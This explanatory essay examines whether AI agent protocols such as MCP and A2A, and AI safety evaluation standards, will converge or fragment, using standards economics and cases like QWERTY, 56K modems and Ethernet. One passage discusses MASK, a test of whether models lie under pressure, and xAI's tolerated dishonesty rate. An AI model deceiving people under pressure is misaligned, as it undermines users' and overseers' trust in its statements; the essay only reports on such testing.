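# Will AI Evaluation Standards and Agent Protocols Converge or Fragment?

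## What standards are, and what convergence would mean for AI

A standard is a published rule that separate parties follow so that their products work together or can be judged by the same measure. Most standards are voluntary. AI companies, standards bodies and governments are now writing standards for AI. Some let AI systems work with other software, some specify how to test a model for danger, and some specify what a developer should disclose about it. Each kind could converge on one common rule or stay split among rivals, and the outcome may differ from one kind to another.

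### Kinds of standard

Compatibility standards are the most familiar kind. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) defines them as design rules that help products work together, such as the thread of nuts and bolts. Similarly, a standard for electric plugs fixes the number, shape and spacing of the pins. It does not cover the quality of the lamp attached to the plug. People notice a mismatch within seconds, because the plug does not fit the socket.

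An evaluation standard is a rule for testing a product or judging the result. In a crash test, the method covers how fast the car goes, what it hits and where the dummies sit, and the pass mark is the most force allowed on a dummy's chest. If two countries use different crash tests, nothing stops working, but buyers may never learn that a car with top marks in one country would have done badly in the other.

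Documentation norms resemble the rules for food labels, which specify the facts a maker must print, and often their order and units, so that shoppers can compare products. These rules don't set a threshold the product must meet, so a maker may sell a very salty sauce as long as the label states the salt content.

Farrell and Simcoe classify roughly 43 per cent of American National Standards, the main US catalogue, as compatibility standards. Much of the rest concerns safety and measuring performance. One product often falls under several kinds of standard, and some can converge while others don't. Electrical plugs, for example, come in more than a dozen types around the world, but international standards guide insulation and safety testing for all of them, according to EVS, Estonia's standards body.

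### Who makes standards

Official bodies are the best-known standards-setters. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together experts from more than 170 countries to write voluntary standards by consensus. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical goods, as does the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, for telecommunications. ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI since 2017, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat, according to ISO. In December 2020, the committee's ISO page showed 6 published standards. By April 2026, iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45.

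Consortia, such as the USB Forum, are groups of companies with an interest in one technology. Open-source foundations keep a specification and its code in public, where outside contributors can propose changes. The Agentic AI Foundation does this for several of the AI protocols discussed below. A single firm can set a standard if enough others depend on it, as Apple does for iPhone applications. Farrell and Simcoe cite researchers who worked with Intel to trace 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop of about 2010. Consortia produced 44 per cent of them, accredited bodies 36 per cent and individual companies 20 per cent.

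*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways governments act on AI standards. The European Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI Act, and regulators will presume that a system meeting those standards meets the Act's requirements. China makes its domestic AI standards mandatory. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

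Formal approval of a standard does not guarantee its adoption. IEC took up the question of a universal household plug in the early 1930s and published a standard in 1986. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *IEC 60906-1 standard household plug* records that Brazil adopted it in 2002 and South Africa in 2013. Few other countries have followed, because switching would mean replacing billions of sockets and appliances. Other standards become established through use, without a vote by an official body. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI systems to tools and data, began at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but the monthly figure had quadrupled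 within the year. A standard can also take both routes, as when Microsoft submitted its document formats to ISO.

### What there is to standardise in AI

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching files or booking a flight. To act, it has to exchange messages with other software. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for which fields those messages contain, what order they are sent in and what counts as an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one such protocol, and its website compares it to a USB-C port. When an agent runs a search through MCP, its request contains the protocol version, the operation, the name of the tool and the search terms, each in a fixed place. A tool that follows the same version of the protocol can read the request no matter who built the agent, which makes agent protocols compatibility standards.

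A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to behave in ways its developer does not want. The leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company combined automated tests with expert assessment, concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached this level, and released it in September 2026 with stronger protections. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully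 help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty". None of these thresholds is a number, so whether a model has crossed one depends a good deal on who makes the assessment.

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training, uses, limits and test results. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Both can change after release, so two people who cite the same card may be citing different results. OpenAI (2026), for example, keeps the GPT-6 Astra card as a web page with dated updates. On 22 September it added a note that it had revised some of the alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix.

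### Convergence, fragmentation and division of labour

Convergence is movement towards one standard for a given job, and fragmentation is the lasting use of rival standards for that job. The hard part is usually deciding whether two standards do the same job. A fair test is whether a user could manage with only one of them. If the user could still do every task, and would lose only the ability to work with people who use the other standard, the two are rivals. If some task could no longer be done, they are complementary.

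Whether two standards compete can change over time. Engineers conceived Bluetooth as a standard for home networks, which made it a rival to Wi-Fi. Farrell and Simcoe note that it lost out in that market but came to be used in headsets, keyboards and other short-range devices.

A large number of standards is therefore not evidence of fragmentation, as the laptop with its 250 standards shows. AI has on the order of a thousand, including drafts. AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database*, a British register, listed more than 500 in May 2026. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* held more than 870 standards and related publications by June 2026, up from about 700 reported by Price (2025) in *Research Tools* in July 2025. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 standards from only four bodies. The counts differ at least partly because compilers disagree about what an AI standard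 is. For example, the British register includes a draft on how smart cities should respond to public health emergencies. All three collections draw on formal standards bodies, so they would not include a company's own safety framework.

Parties doing the same job can also converge in one respect and still differ in others. Four respects matter for AI, and crash testing provides an example of each.

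| Level | What the parties share | In a crash test |
|---|---|---|
| Format | How they record the result | The same fields and units in the report |
| Method | How they run the test | The same speed, barrier and dummies |
| Threshold | What counts as passing | The same limit on chest force |
| Acceptance | Whose results they rely on | A pass in one country allows sale in another |

Formats can converge even if rules don't. Faveri and colleagues give the example of the shipping container, which crosses borders in a standard size while each country keeps its own speed limits, side of the road and rules on what the container may hold. *Position* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, a minimal machine-readable account of a system's risks that a company could reuse under several legal regimes. The requirements of those regimes could still differ.

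The EU and the United States both used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a regulatory measure, but they set different thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the American Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the European threshold but not the American one. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, which removed the mismatch without any agreement on a common threshold.

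Acceptance can lag behind the other levels or run ahead of them. Two authorities may use the same test and pass mark, yet each insist on running the test itself. Many countries, however, let visitors drive on foreign licences even though their driving tests differ. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates. Faveri and colleagues list it among the aims of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed institutes formed in 2024. ISO and IEC are drafting guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems. OIML's *International Standards on AI* gives 3 November 2026 as the closing date for comments on the draft. Common guidance might make it easier for one country to trust another's certificates, but it would not oblige any country to accept them.

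### Three hard cases

MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A) are both open protocols for agents, but they do different jobs. An agent uses MCP to call a tool and A2A to hand work to another agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A treats the other agent as closed. The caller gets a card describing the agent, a number for the task and the stages the task passes through, but can't see the agent's tools, memory or plan. The agent that takes the job will often call MCP tools to finish it, and the A2A Project recommends using both protocols.

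In its July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) turned an experimental feature into an official extension. It lets a tool answer a request with a task, which the agent can then check on, update or cancel. This is fairly close to what A2A does between agents. If developers started using the extension to delegate work, the two protocols would compete for part of the same job, much as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi once did.

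Versions of a single protocol can also be incompatible. A2A's version 1.0, which its developers froze in March 2026, changed the message format so much that it broke every program written to read version 0.3, as Ghumare describes in the second part of the same guide. A client that supports only 0.3 gets an error when it calls an agent that offers only 1.0, so for those two programs A2A is two standards.

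Whether this is fragmentation depends on how long it lasts. An agent can advertise both versions, and the project's software kits include a compatibility mode, so the old version can fade without cutting anyone off. The changeover is still uneven, as the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the freeze. MCP's July 2026 release also broke with its predecessor by removing the opening exchange that used to set up a session between agent and tool. The maintainers do not intend to do this regularly, and their new policy requires at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. A changeover that takes about that long is ordinary replacement, but it would be fragmentation if a large share of agents still supported only A2A 0.3 several years from now.

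In the third case, laboratories converge on a test method but set different pass marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule from Elon Musk's company xAI that requires a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Suppose a second laboratory ran MASK in the same way but required a rate below 10 per cent. A model that lied in 30 per cent of cases would pass at xAI and fail at the second laboratory.

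Outsiders can still compare the models, because the 30 per cent is the same measurement at both laboratories, and they can judge it against a pass mark of their own. If the two laboratories had agreed on "below one in two" but used different tests of honesty, the matching numbers would have meant very little. A common method is therefore more useful than a common pass mark for comparing models. Even with the same test and the same pass mark, two laboratories could act differently, because xAI's framework allows for the benefits of a release to outweigh the risks a particular benchmark identifies.

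### Four routes to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes by which separately made products can become compatible. In a market contest, the sponsors of rival designs (the companies or states that gain if their design wins) compete for early users until one design pulls ahead, as with Blu-ray and HD-DVD. In a committee, interested parties in a standards body negotiate until enough of them agree. In the third route, a dominant company, a large customer or a government imposes the standard, as the US Federal Communications Commission did in the switch to digital television. The fourth is a converter, a device or program that translates between standards so nobody has to give up their own. A shop that accepts several kinds of payment card gets much the same result by adopting them all. The routes can also combine. The contest between two designs of 56K modem, for example, ended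 in a formal standard with elements of both. These routes concern compatibility, and not all of them apply to evaluation. Committees and governments write crash tests too, but a converter for crash tests is hard to picture, since no device can turn the result of a frontal collision into the result of a side impact.

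## Network effects and when a market settles on one standard

When standards compete in a market, each adopter chooses for itself. Whether they settle on one standard depends largely on the strength of its network effects. A standard has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. Network effects are direct when users gain from contact with each other. For example, each new telephone subscriber gives existing subscribers another person to call, and each new speaker of a language gives its other speakers another person to talk to.

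An indirect network effect works through the other side of a market. When many people own a games console, more studios make games for it, so each owner has more to play, though a single stranger's purchase gives other owners almost nothing. Extra buyers can also push up prices, so the effect exists only where the gain from extra sellers outweighs the price increase.

A protocol for messages between agents has a direct network effect, because each agent that adopts it is one more that the others can reach. The network effect of a protocol that connects agents to tools is mostly indirect, because agent developers want the protocol with the most tools and toolmakers want the one with the most agents.

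Either kind of effect can lead to tipping, the point after which each adoption of one standard encourages more and its rivals lose share. David (1985) illustrates this in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next. In this simple version, the colours can settle into a stable mix. But if a lead raises a colour's chances strongly enough, one colour's share eventually approaches 100 per cent. Nobody can tell at the start which colour that will be, because it depends heavily on the first few draws.

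The adoption of a standard can go wrong in three ways. With excess inertia, adopters stay on a worse standard even though they would gain by switching together. With excess momentum, they rush to a new standard even though the switch does more harm than good. With splintering, they divide among incompatible standards and lose part of the network benefit.

### A hundred toolmakers

Suppose a hundred companies make tools for AI agents, and each uses one of two protocols that do the same job. With no other users, protocol X is worth 10 to a toolmaker and protocol Y, which has a better design, is worth 12. Each protocol's value to a toolmaker rises by 0.2 for every other toolmaker that uses it.

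All hundred companies start on X, so each gets 10 + 0.2 × 99 = 29.8. If they all moved to Y, each would get 31.8. A company that moves alone gets only 12, because no other company uses Y.

If *n* of the other 99 toolmakers use Y, a toolmaker gets 12 + 0.2*n* on Y and 10 + 0.2(99 − *n*) on X. Y is therefore the better choice when at least 45 others use it. From then on, each switch makes the next one more attractive, and the market tips to Y. If fewer than 45 others use Y, a toolmaker does better to stay on X, or to return to it after switching.

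The changeover itself causes losses. If 45 companies switched together, the rest would follow, but until they did, each of the 45 would get 20.8, which is 9 less than before. The eventual gain is 2, so if these are yearly figures, a company would lose as much in one year at the low point as it would gain in four and a half years on Y. An industry that stays on a slightly worse standard may therefore be choosing sensibly, and its inertia is "excess" only if the gain from switching would have covered the losses along the way.

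### What the firms know about each other

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry on an inferior standard. In the model, firms on an old standard decide in turn whether to move to a new one. Each firm can see what earlier firms did and gains from making the same choice as the others. The industry does not get trapped if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, meaning that each knows what the others stand to gain.

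The reasoning runs backwards from the last firm. If 99 toolmakers have already moved to Y, the last one gets 31.8 by following and 10 by staying, so it follows. The 99th toolmaker knows this, so if the 98 before it have moved, it can move too and be sure of 31.8, the best result available to anyone. The same argument applies to each earlier toolmaker, back to the first, which moves because it can count on all the others to follow, even without a signed agreement.

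Farrell and Klemperer say this result holds only if one trusts long chains of such reasoning. The first toolmaker must be confident that 99 others will work out the same argument, and that each of them is confident about the rest. Such confidence seems hard to reach with a hundred companies, though perhaps not with three.

The trap comes back when firms have incomplete information. *Splintering and Inertia in Network Industries* (Kretschmer, 2007) uses a simplified version of Farrell and Saloner's model, in which each of two firms is one of three types. An enthusiast moves early, a follower moves only after the other firm has moved, and an intransigent never moves. Neither firm knows the other's type.

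Suppose a follower gains 2 if both firms move and loses 2 if it moves alone, and it thinks there is an even chance that the other firm is intransigent. Its average gain from moving first is then zero. It waits, because it loses nothing by waiting and can still join the other firm if that firm turns out to be an enthusiast. If the other firm is also a follower, it waits for the same reason, and both stay on the old standard even though each would have gained 2 if both had moved.

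Farrell and Saloner also consider how far communication can solve the problem. Two followers who told each other the truth would both switch. But nothing forces firms to be truthful, and a firm that would lose from the change has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance to discourage the others.

### When tastes differ

So far every toolmaker has preferred Y. In the next case, half prefer X and half prefer Y. Each values its favourite at 12 and the other protocol at 10, and the network effect is again 0.2.

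An even split is stable because a supporter of X gets 12 + 0.2 × 49 = 21.8 by staying and would get only 20 by moving to Y. Moving pays off only once 55 others use Y, so five defections from X are enough to start the rest moving. Once everyone is on Y, its supporters get 31.8 and X's supporters get 29.8. Even X's supporters are 8 better off than they were in the split, but they would have gained 2 more if everyone had settled on X, so both sides may hold out for the protocol they prefer.

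If the network effect falls to 0.01, supporters of X never leave it. Even with all 99 others on Y, a supporter of X would get 12 by staying alone and 10.99 by switching. The split is now also better overall, since each user gets 12.49, compared with an average of 11.99 if everyone used the same protocol.

A common standard can last if the network effect is above about 0.02, and an even split can last if it is below 2. Within this hundredfold range, the market can stay united or divided, depending on where it started and what adopters expect. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) notes that theoretical models of competing platforms typically allow both outcomes, so the platforms might coexist or the market might tip to either of them.

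Adopters can also adopt neither standard. Kretschmer gives the example of quadraphonic sound, which came in two incompatible versions and put off many buyers, who feared ending up with the one that failed. In Kretschmer's model, a second new technology makes even enthusiasts warier of moving early, because the other firm may move at the same time and pick the rival. For some values, nobody adopts either technology, although a single new technology would have succeeded. But a second technology also raises the chance that a firm finds one it likes enough to adopt, and the firms can be better off on balance for having both.

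### The 56K modem contest

In *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, Rysman (2003) tries to explain why the American modem market didn't settle on one standard in 1997, even though it looked certain to. A modem connected a home computer to an internet provider over a telephone line. Early that year, two groups of firms launched faster models, known as 56K, at almost the same time. The two designs performed equally well, but if a customer and a provider had different ones, the connection dropped to 33K. Sales of both were very disappointing.

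Rysman's model has three internet providers and a large number of consumers, who can each adopt standard A, adopt standard B or wait. A small group of enthusiasts favours each standard and buys early. The remaining consumers have no preference. In the main example, they outnumber each group of enthusiasts ten to one, but each wants only a fifth as much service. A provider can copy the leader, which improves its chances of being on the standard the big group eventually chooses, or pick the other standard and face less price competition in the meantime.

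In one of the model's two interesting outcomes, the market standardises fairly quickly because the big group buys whichever standard gets a small lead, and providers follow. Once one provider has adopted a standard, each of the other two has a 44 per cent chance of choosing the same one in the next period and a 26 per cent chance of choosing its rival.

In the other outcome, the big group of consumers waits until a critical mass of providers has settled on one standard. While they wait, a small lead for one standard brings its providers few extra customers, so providers have less reason to follow each other and they split between the standards. A small lead is then a poor guide to which standard will win, so consumers are right to wait. Rysman argues that this happened with 56K modems. In the model, the delay can arise only if price competition is strong enough relative to the network effect.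 If there is only one standard, everyone adopts at once.

Both camps blamed the standards war for their poor sales and took the matter to the ITU, which issued a compromise standard, V.90, in early 1998. Sales rose sharply straight away. That timing makes it hard to believe that people simply didn't want faster modems. It is weaker evidence for Rysman's explanation, because buyers who merely feared choosing the losing design would also have started buying then, whatever the providers' motives. *Coordination costs and standard setting*, another study of the case, argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, and examines how market events and negotiations inside the ITU affected each other.

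The market therefore did not settle on a single standard on its own within a year, even though the products were identical and the network effect was strong. In Rysman's model, a central authority can remove the delay by eliminating one of the standards, much as European governments backed a single system for digital mobile phones.

### QWERTY and the worse standard

Modem makers ended up with a standard that few people regretted. A more worrying possibility is that a market settles firmly on a bad one. Economists have argued about this for forty years, using the typewriter keyboard as their main example.

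David's account begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon appeared with designs that did not jam in the same way. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

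David attributes this to touch typing. It came in during the late 1880s, and its early teachers adapted it to the Remington. Employers wanted machines the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most employers had, which is an indirect network effect. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. In David's view, the industry had standardised too early, "on the wrong system".

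The last step needs evidence that another layout was better. David's main evidence is a wartime US Navy experiment with the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. It found that the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in *Reason* magazine, criticized the Navy study. In that study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who received more QWERTY training gained 28 per cent. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Using the average of the first four tests instead of the first test alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain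 by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

In a better-controlled test in the 1950s, Earle Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. If this result is right, an office should not have retrained its typists. The test doesn't show which layout a beginner should learn, and the studies of beginners are poor. Dvorak's own compared pupils of different ages in different schools.

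Liebowitz and Margolis also ask why no large employer retrained its typists if retraining paid for itself in ten days. David answers that firms hesitate to pay for skills that workers can take to their next job. That is a reasonable explanation when training takes a long time to pay off, but with a ten-day payback, a typist would only have to stay about two weeks for the employer to recover the cost. Employers' lack of interest is a good reason to doubt the Navy's figure.

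Liebowitz and Margolis's historical argument is less convincing. They found that typing contests were common in the 1880s and that QWERTY had serious competitors, and they conclude that the other keyboards could not surpass it. Yet they also report that Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout, while the QWERTY champion Frank McGurrin won a five-minute dictation contest with 95.8. A demonstration and a dictation are different tests, but these speeds hardly show that QWERTY won on merit. Liebowitz and Margolis also infer that the rival keyboards had no real advantage because they failed. This assumes that markets pick the better product, which is the point in dispute.

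Later research has not ended the argument. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability calculations and electronic searches to check disputed claims about the keyboard's origins, and strongly supported David. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that David's article left many people with two important misconceptions about QWERTY.

Laboratory experiments avoid the confusion in historical cases about which option was worse, because the experimenter knows. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms. The participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST (2010), where Hossain worked, summarized the finding by saying that the market always went to the superior platform.

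*Platform selection in the lab* reports a successful replication, but coordination broke down in later versions of the experiment, so "always" was too strong. It broke down, for example, when the payoffs were raised for combinations of choices that players would not be expected to settle on, even though no one's best response changed. Results also got worse when the inferior platform began as a monopoly, which is close to the position of the hundred toolmakers, who all start on X.

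QWERTY is decent evidence that a market can settle on a standard early and keep it for more than a century. It is weak evidence that markets lock in a *worse* standard, because nobody has shown that the loss from using it was large. This suggests that an AI protocol with a small flaw may well survive, while one with a flaw that seriously burdens its users is more likely to be replaced, since a large enough advantage can justify switching.

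### The prediction, and what to measure

A market is more likely to settle on one standard when network effects are strong and adopters have similar preferences, and more likely to keep several when effects are weak and preferences vary. If effects are weak but preferences are similar, adopters may still end up on the same standard because each prefers it. If effects are strong but preferences differ, either one standard or several can last, and early events matter most.

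Whether an AI standard has strong network effects is partly a question of fact. The measurements below would help to answer it.

| What to measure | Sign that one standard will win | Sign that several will last |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each extra adopter | Use of a tool rises markedly as more agents adopt its protocol | Use hardly changes |
| Cost of supporting a second standard | Months of engineering work | A few hours, or a cheap converter |
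| Users' rankings of the standards | Most users prefer the same one | Different industries or countries prefer different ones |
| Choices of new adopters | The leader's share of new adopters exceeds its share of existing ones | Smaller standards hold or increase their share |
| Loss from being the odd one out | Customers or partners leave | Nobody outside the company notices |

A software toolmaker does not need to choose between two protocols if supporting the second costs less than the additional partners are worth. The two protocols can then coexist without cutting anyone off. In Rysman's model, by contrast, each internet provider can adopt only one standard.

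When another developer adopts an evaluation standard, the main benefit is that outsiders can compare more models, though an auditor who has learned the method can also reuse it. One could measure that benefit by checking whether buyers or regulators treat a developer worse for using an unusual test. If they don't, the developer can keep its own test indefinitely, much as the supporters of X kept X when the network effect was 0.01.

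Raw adoption figures are weak evidence that a market is settling on one standard. MCP's downloads have grown rapidly, but this would be expected whether the market was tipping toward MCP or MCP was growing alongside its rivals in a booming industry. Each protocol's share of new adopters would distinguish the two cases, provided the count separates tools that support only one protocol from those that support more than one.

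## What sponsors gain by opening or withholding a standard

The hundred toolmakers in the previous section chose between two protocols that nobody owned. Many standards have a sponsor, though, and a sponsor that wants a common standard usually wants others to adopt its own. Firms that would all gain from agreement can therefore spend years fighting over whose design to use.

### Why firms that want agreement still fight

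Farrell and Simcoe describe the problem as a game between two firms, each with its own design. If each firm keeps its own design, each gets a payoff of B. If they agree on one design, each gets C, and the firm that designed it gets an extra D. As long as C is greater than B, both firms gain from agreeing, even the one that gives up its design.

Suppose B is 4 and C is 6. The table shows what happens when D rises from 1 to 5.

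| Outcome | D = 1 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own design | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both use one design | 7 for the winner, 6 for the loser | 11 for the winner, 6 for the loser |

The loser gets 6 whether D is 1 or 5, so it prefers agreement to a split either way. But a larger D makes winning worth more, so a firm has more reason to risk a split. A firm can accept its rival's design and get 6, or hold out for its own and get 4 if the rival holds out too. When D is 1, holding out is better on average only if the rival has more than a two-in-three chance of giving in. When D is 5, any chance above two in seven is enough. Suppose each firm puts the chance at one in two. If D is 1, both are ready to concede, and a short conversation can settle which one does, but if D is 5, both hold out and each gets 4.

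Simcoe and Watson (2019) similarly conclude in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* that talk should be enough to agree on a standard when the private gain is small, but that negotiation gets hard when each firm has sunk money into its own design.

D can come from several sources. A firm whose design wins doesn't have to rebuild its products or replace equipment its customers already own. It may also collect patent royalties, or have products ready months before its rivals. Simcoe and Watson cite a case study of Wi-Fi in which chip makers sold products before the standard was finished and pushed the committee towards those products' designs.

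Firms can sometimes divide D between them. In the 56K modem contest, US Robotics seemed to be ahead, yet it quickly endorsed the ITU's compromise. According to Simcoe and Watson, citing an earlier study, its lead had persuaded Rockwell and others to include much of US Robotics' intellectual property in the new standard. US Robotics would no longer distribute Rockwell's technology under licence, as it had with older modems. On this account, US Robotics never expected the market to tip its way, and fought for early sales to get better settlement terms.

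### How sponsors try to win

A firm must first decide whether it wants compatibility. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, distinguish competition to establish a standard from the more conventional competition between firms that share one. The two call for different tactics and may use up different amounts of the industry's profits. Firms may also prefer different ones.

For firms that do fight over a standard, one basic tactic in Varian's lecture slides *Standards wars* (1998) is to build up users before a rival can. Sony did this by putting a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation, so everyone who bought the console for its games also got a player for the disc format. Varian warns that rapid technical progress can undo an early lead.

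The other tactic is to manage expectations. People want the standard that others will use, so a sponsor may win simply by convincing them that it will. It can announce a product long before the product exists, if only to make buyers wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study that found that announcing a rival format, DIVX, temporarily slowed DVD adoption.

Alliances help with both, because each ally brings its own customers and makes the sponsor's forecast easier to believe. Memos and letters collected in Metcalfe and Bell (2018) show how one firm recruited allies. In 1981 Gordon Bell, head of engineering at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, wanted the industry to adopt Ethernet, a way of connecting the computers in a building. He urged colleagues to hold regular meetings, show who had signed up, and call people at firms such as Hewlett-Packard "to get them committed". That November,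 the president of the British computer maker ICL told Bell that customers were all buying Ethernet without understanding it. ICL's engineers disliked the protocols Xerox had built on top of Ethernet, but they wanted to support Ethernet, partly because of its commercial momentum.

### Why a sponsor gives a standard away

Suppose a company must spend 5 to build a product for a sponsor's standard and expects 8 in revenue from it. Once the company has spent the 5, the sponsor can raise its licence fee to almost 8, and the company will still pay because it would earn nothing if it stopped. A company that expects this won't build the product. If the sponsor could commit to a fee of 1, the company would build the product and keep 2, and the sponsor would get 1 instead of nothing.

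A promise to keep the fee low isn't very convincing, because the sponsor will have a reason to break it later. Farrell and Simcoe explain that a sponsor can make the promise credible by handing the standard to a standards body, which admits competitors and often requires patent holders to license on reasonable terms.

A sponsor may also give a standard away to make the products used with its own cheaper, so that it can charge more for its own. If an office will pay up to 1,000 for a printer connected to its network, and the connection costs 400, the printer can't sell for more than 600. If an open standard attracts enough makers of connecting parts to lower the cost of the connection to 100, the printer can sell for up to 900. Varian recommends that firms that have already won a standards war "commoditize complementary products", and gives Intel as an example.

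### Xerox and Ethernet

Bob Metcalfe invented Ethernet at Xerox in 1973, and Xerox patented it. History of Computer Communications' *DIX (Digital Equipment Corporation, Intel, and Xerox)* describes what happened next, based on the recollections of those involved. David Liddle of Xerox recalled that the company offered Digital and Intel licences for $1,000 each. In return, Intel had to make Ethernet chips, and Digital had to design and make a low-cost transceiver, which connects a machine to the cable. All three had to support Ethernet in their future products but could also use other networks.

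Xerox gave up royalties in exchange for a supply of parts and the support of two large companies. Its president apparently understood the benefit at once and called it a great idea to trade patent rights for improvements and a commitment to make parts.

Intel wanted customers for its chips, so it paid to print about 25,000 copies of the Ethernet specification, which it released with Digital and Xerox on 30 September 1980, according to History of Computer Communications. It also pushed for a very complex controller chip, because it was good at making complex chips and Kaufman, its manager on the project, wanted to set a level of complexity that every competitor would have to match. The partners had agreed on Ethernet but still competed for advantage in its details.

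Proposing an open standard could also help a sponsor reassure investors. In April 1982 Bell suggested answers for Digital's president, Ken Olsen, to give to a financial audience. In one, Olsen would say that users were demanding an open standard and "We're the only one who's proposed it." Two years later Bell wondered in a letter to Metcalfe whether IBM had licensed the patent on token ring, a rival design, to keep its own network proprietary.

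The three companies had to put their joint work in the public domain to avoid antitrust trouble, so publication alone doesn't show that they expected to profit from it. The cheap licences are better evidence, because Liddle had to persuade Xerox's president that offering them was in the company's interest.

Ethernet's openness did not win over every firm, since a low licence fee does little for one that would rather see its own design chosen. IEEE Computer Magazine recounts that IBM wanted a ring-shaped network with scheduled delivery, while General Motors and Boeing wanted IBM's assured delivery on a layout more like Ethernet's.

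### What a leader keeps closed

Firms usually want to standardise technology that complements their own and leave room to differ where they have an edge. Farrell and Simcoe mention Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several standards bodies to stop new standards from encroaching on its core technology.

A firm with far more users than its rivals may not want compatibility on any terms. Suppose the leader gets 10 and its rival gets 4 if their designs stay separate, and each gets 6 if they share one. With a common standard, the rival would gain 2 and the leader would lose 4, so the rival's gain couldn't cover the leader's loss. Customers might gain much more than 4, but they don't take part in the negotiation.

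Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington's *Avoiding market dominance* finds this pattern in a model where firms choose whether to make their products compatible. Firms with similar numbers of users do so to expand the market, but a firm that gets well ahead by chance may stop. In the model, the firms' pricing tends to keep the gap from growing that wide. AOL, whose instant messenger was the largest of the 1990s, did get that far ahead. It had published its messaging protocol on the internet, but it blocked rivals' early attempts to connect without permission.

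Microsoft's conduct in the same decade is the best-known case. Netscape's Navigator, released in 1994, was the first commercially important web browser. Sun Microsystems' Java programming language let developers write programs that ran on different operating systems. Both threatened Windows because people could leave it more easily if their programs and documents worked on other systems.

In a 1995 memo, Bill Gates called for a browser with features that favoured Windows users, for computer makers to preinstall it, and for Microsoft's own document protocol to become the way people shared rich documents online. Simcoe and Watson report that Internet Explorer's usage share rose from just over 3 per cent in 1996 to more than 30 per cent in 1998 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Internet Explorer and its rival each added features the other lacked, and some developers had to build two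 versions of their websites.

Critics called Microsoft's strategy "embrace, extend and extinguish". A firm supports an open standard, adds features that rivals can't or won't copy, and then relies on its many users to make the altered version the de facto standard. With Java, Microsoft left out certain components and put its own extensions into the tools it gave developers. The trial judge in the American antitrust case found these actions inconsistent with Microsoft's claim that it was only making Java run better on Windows.

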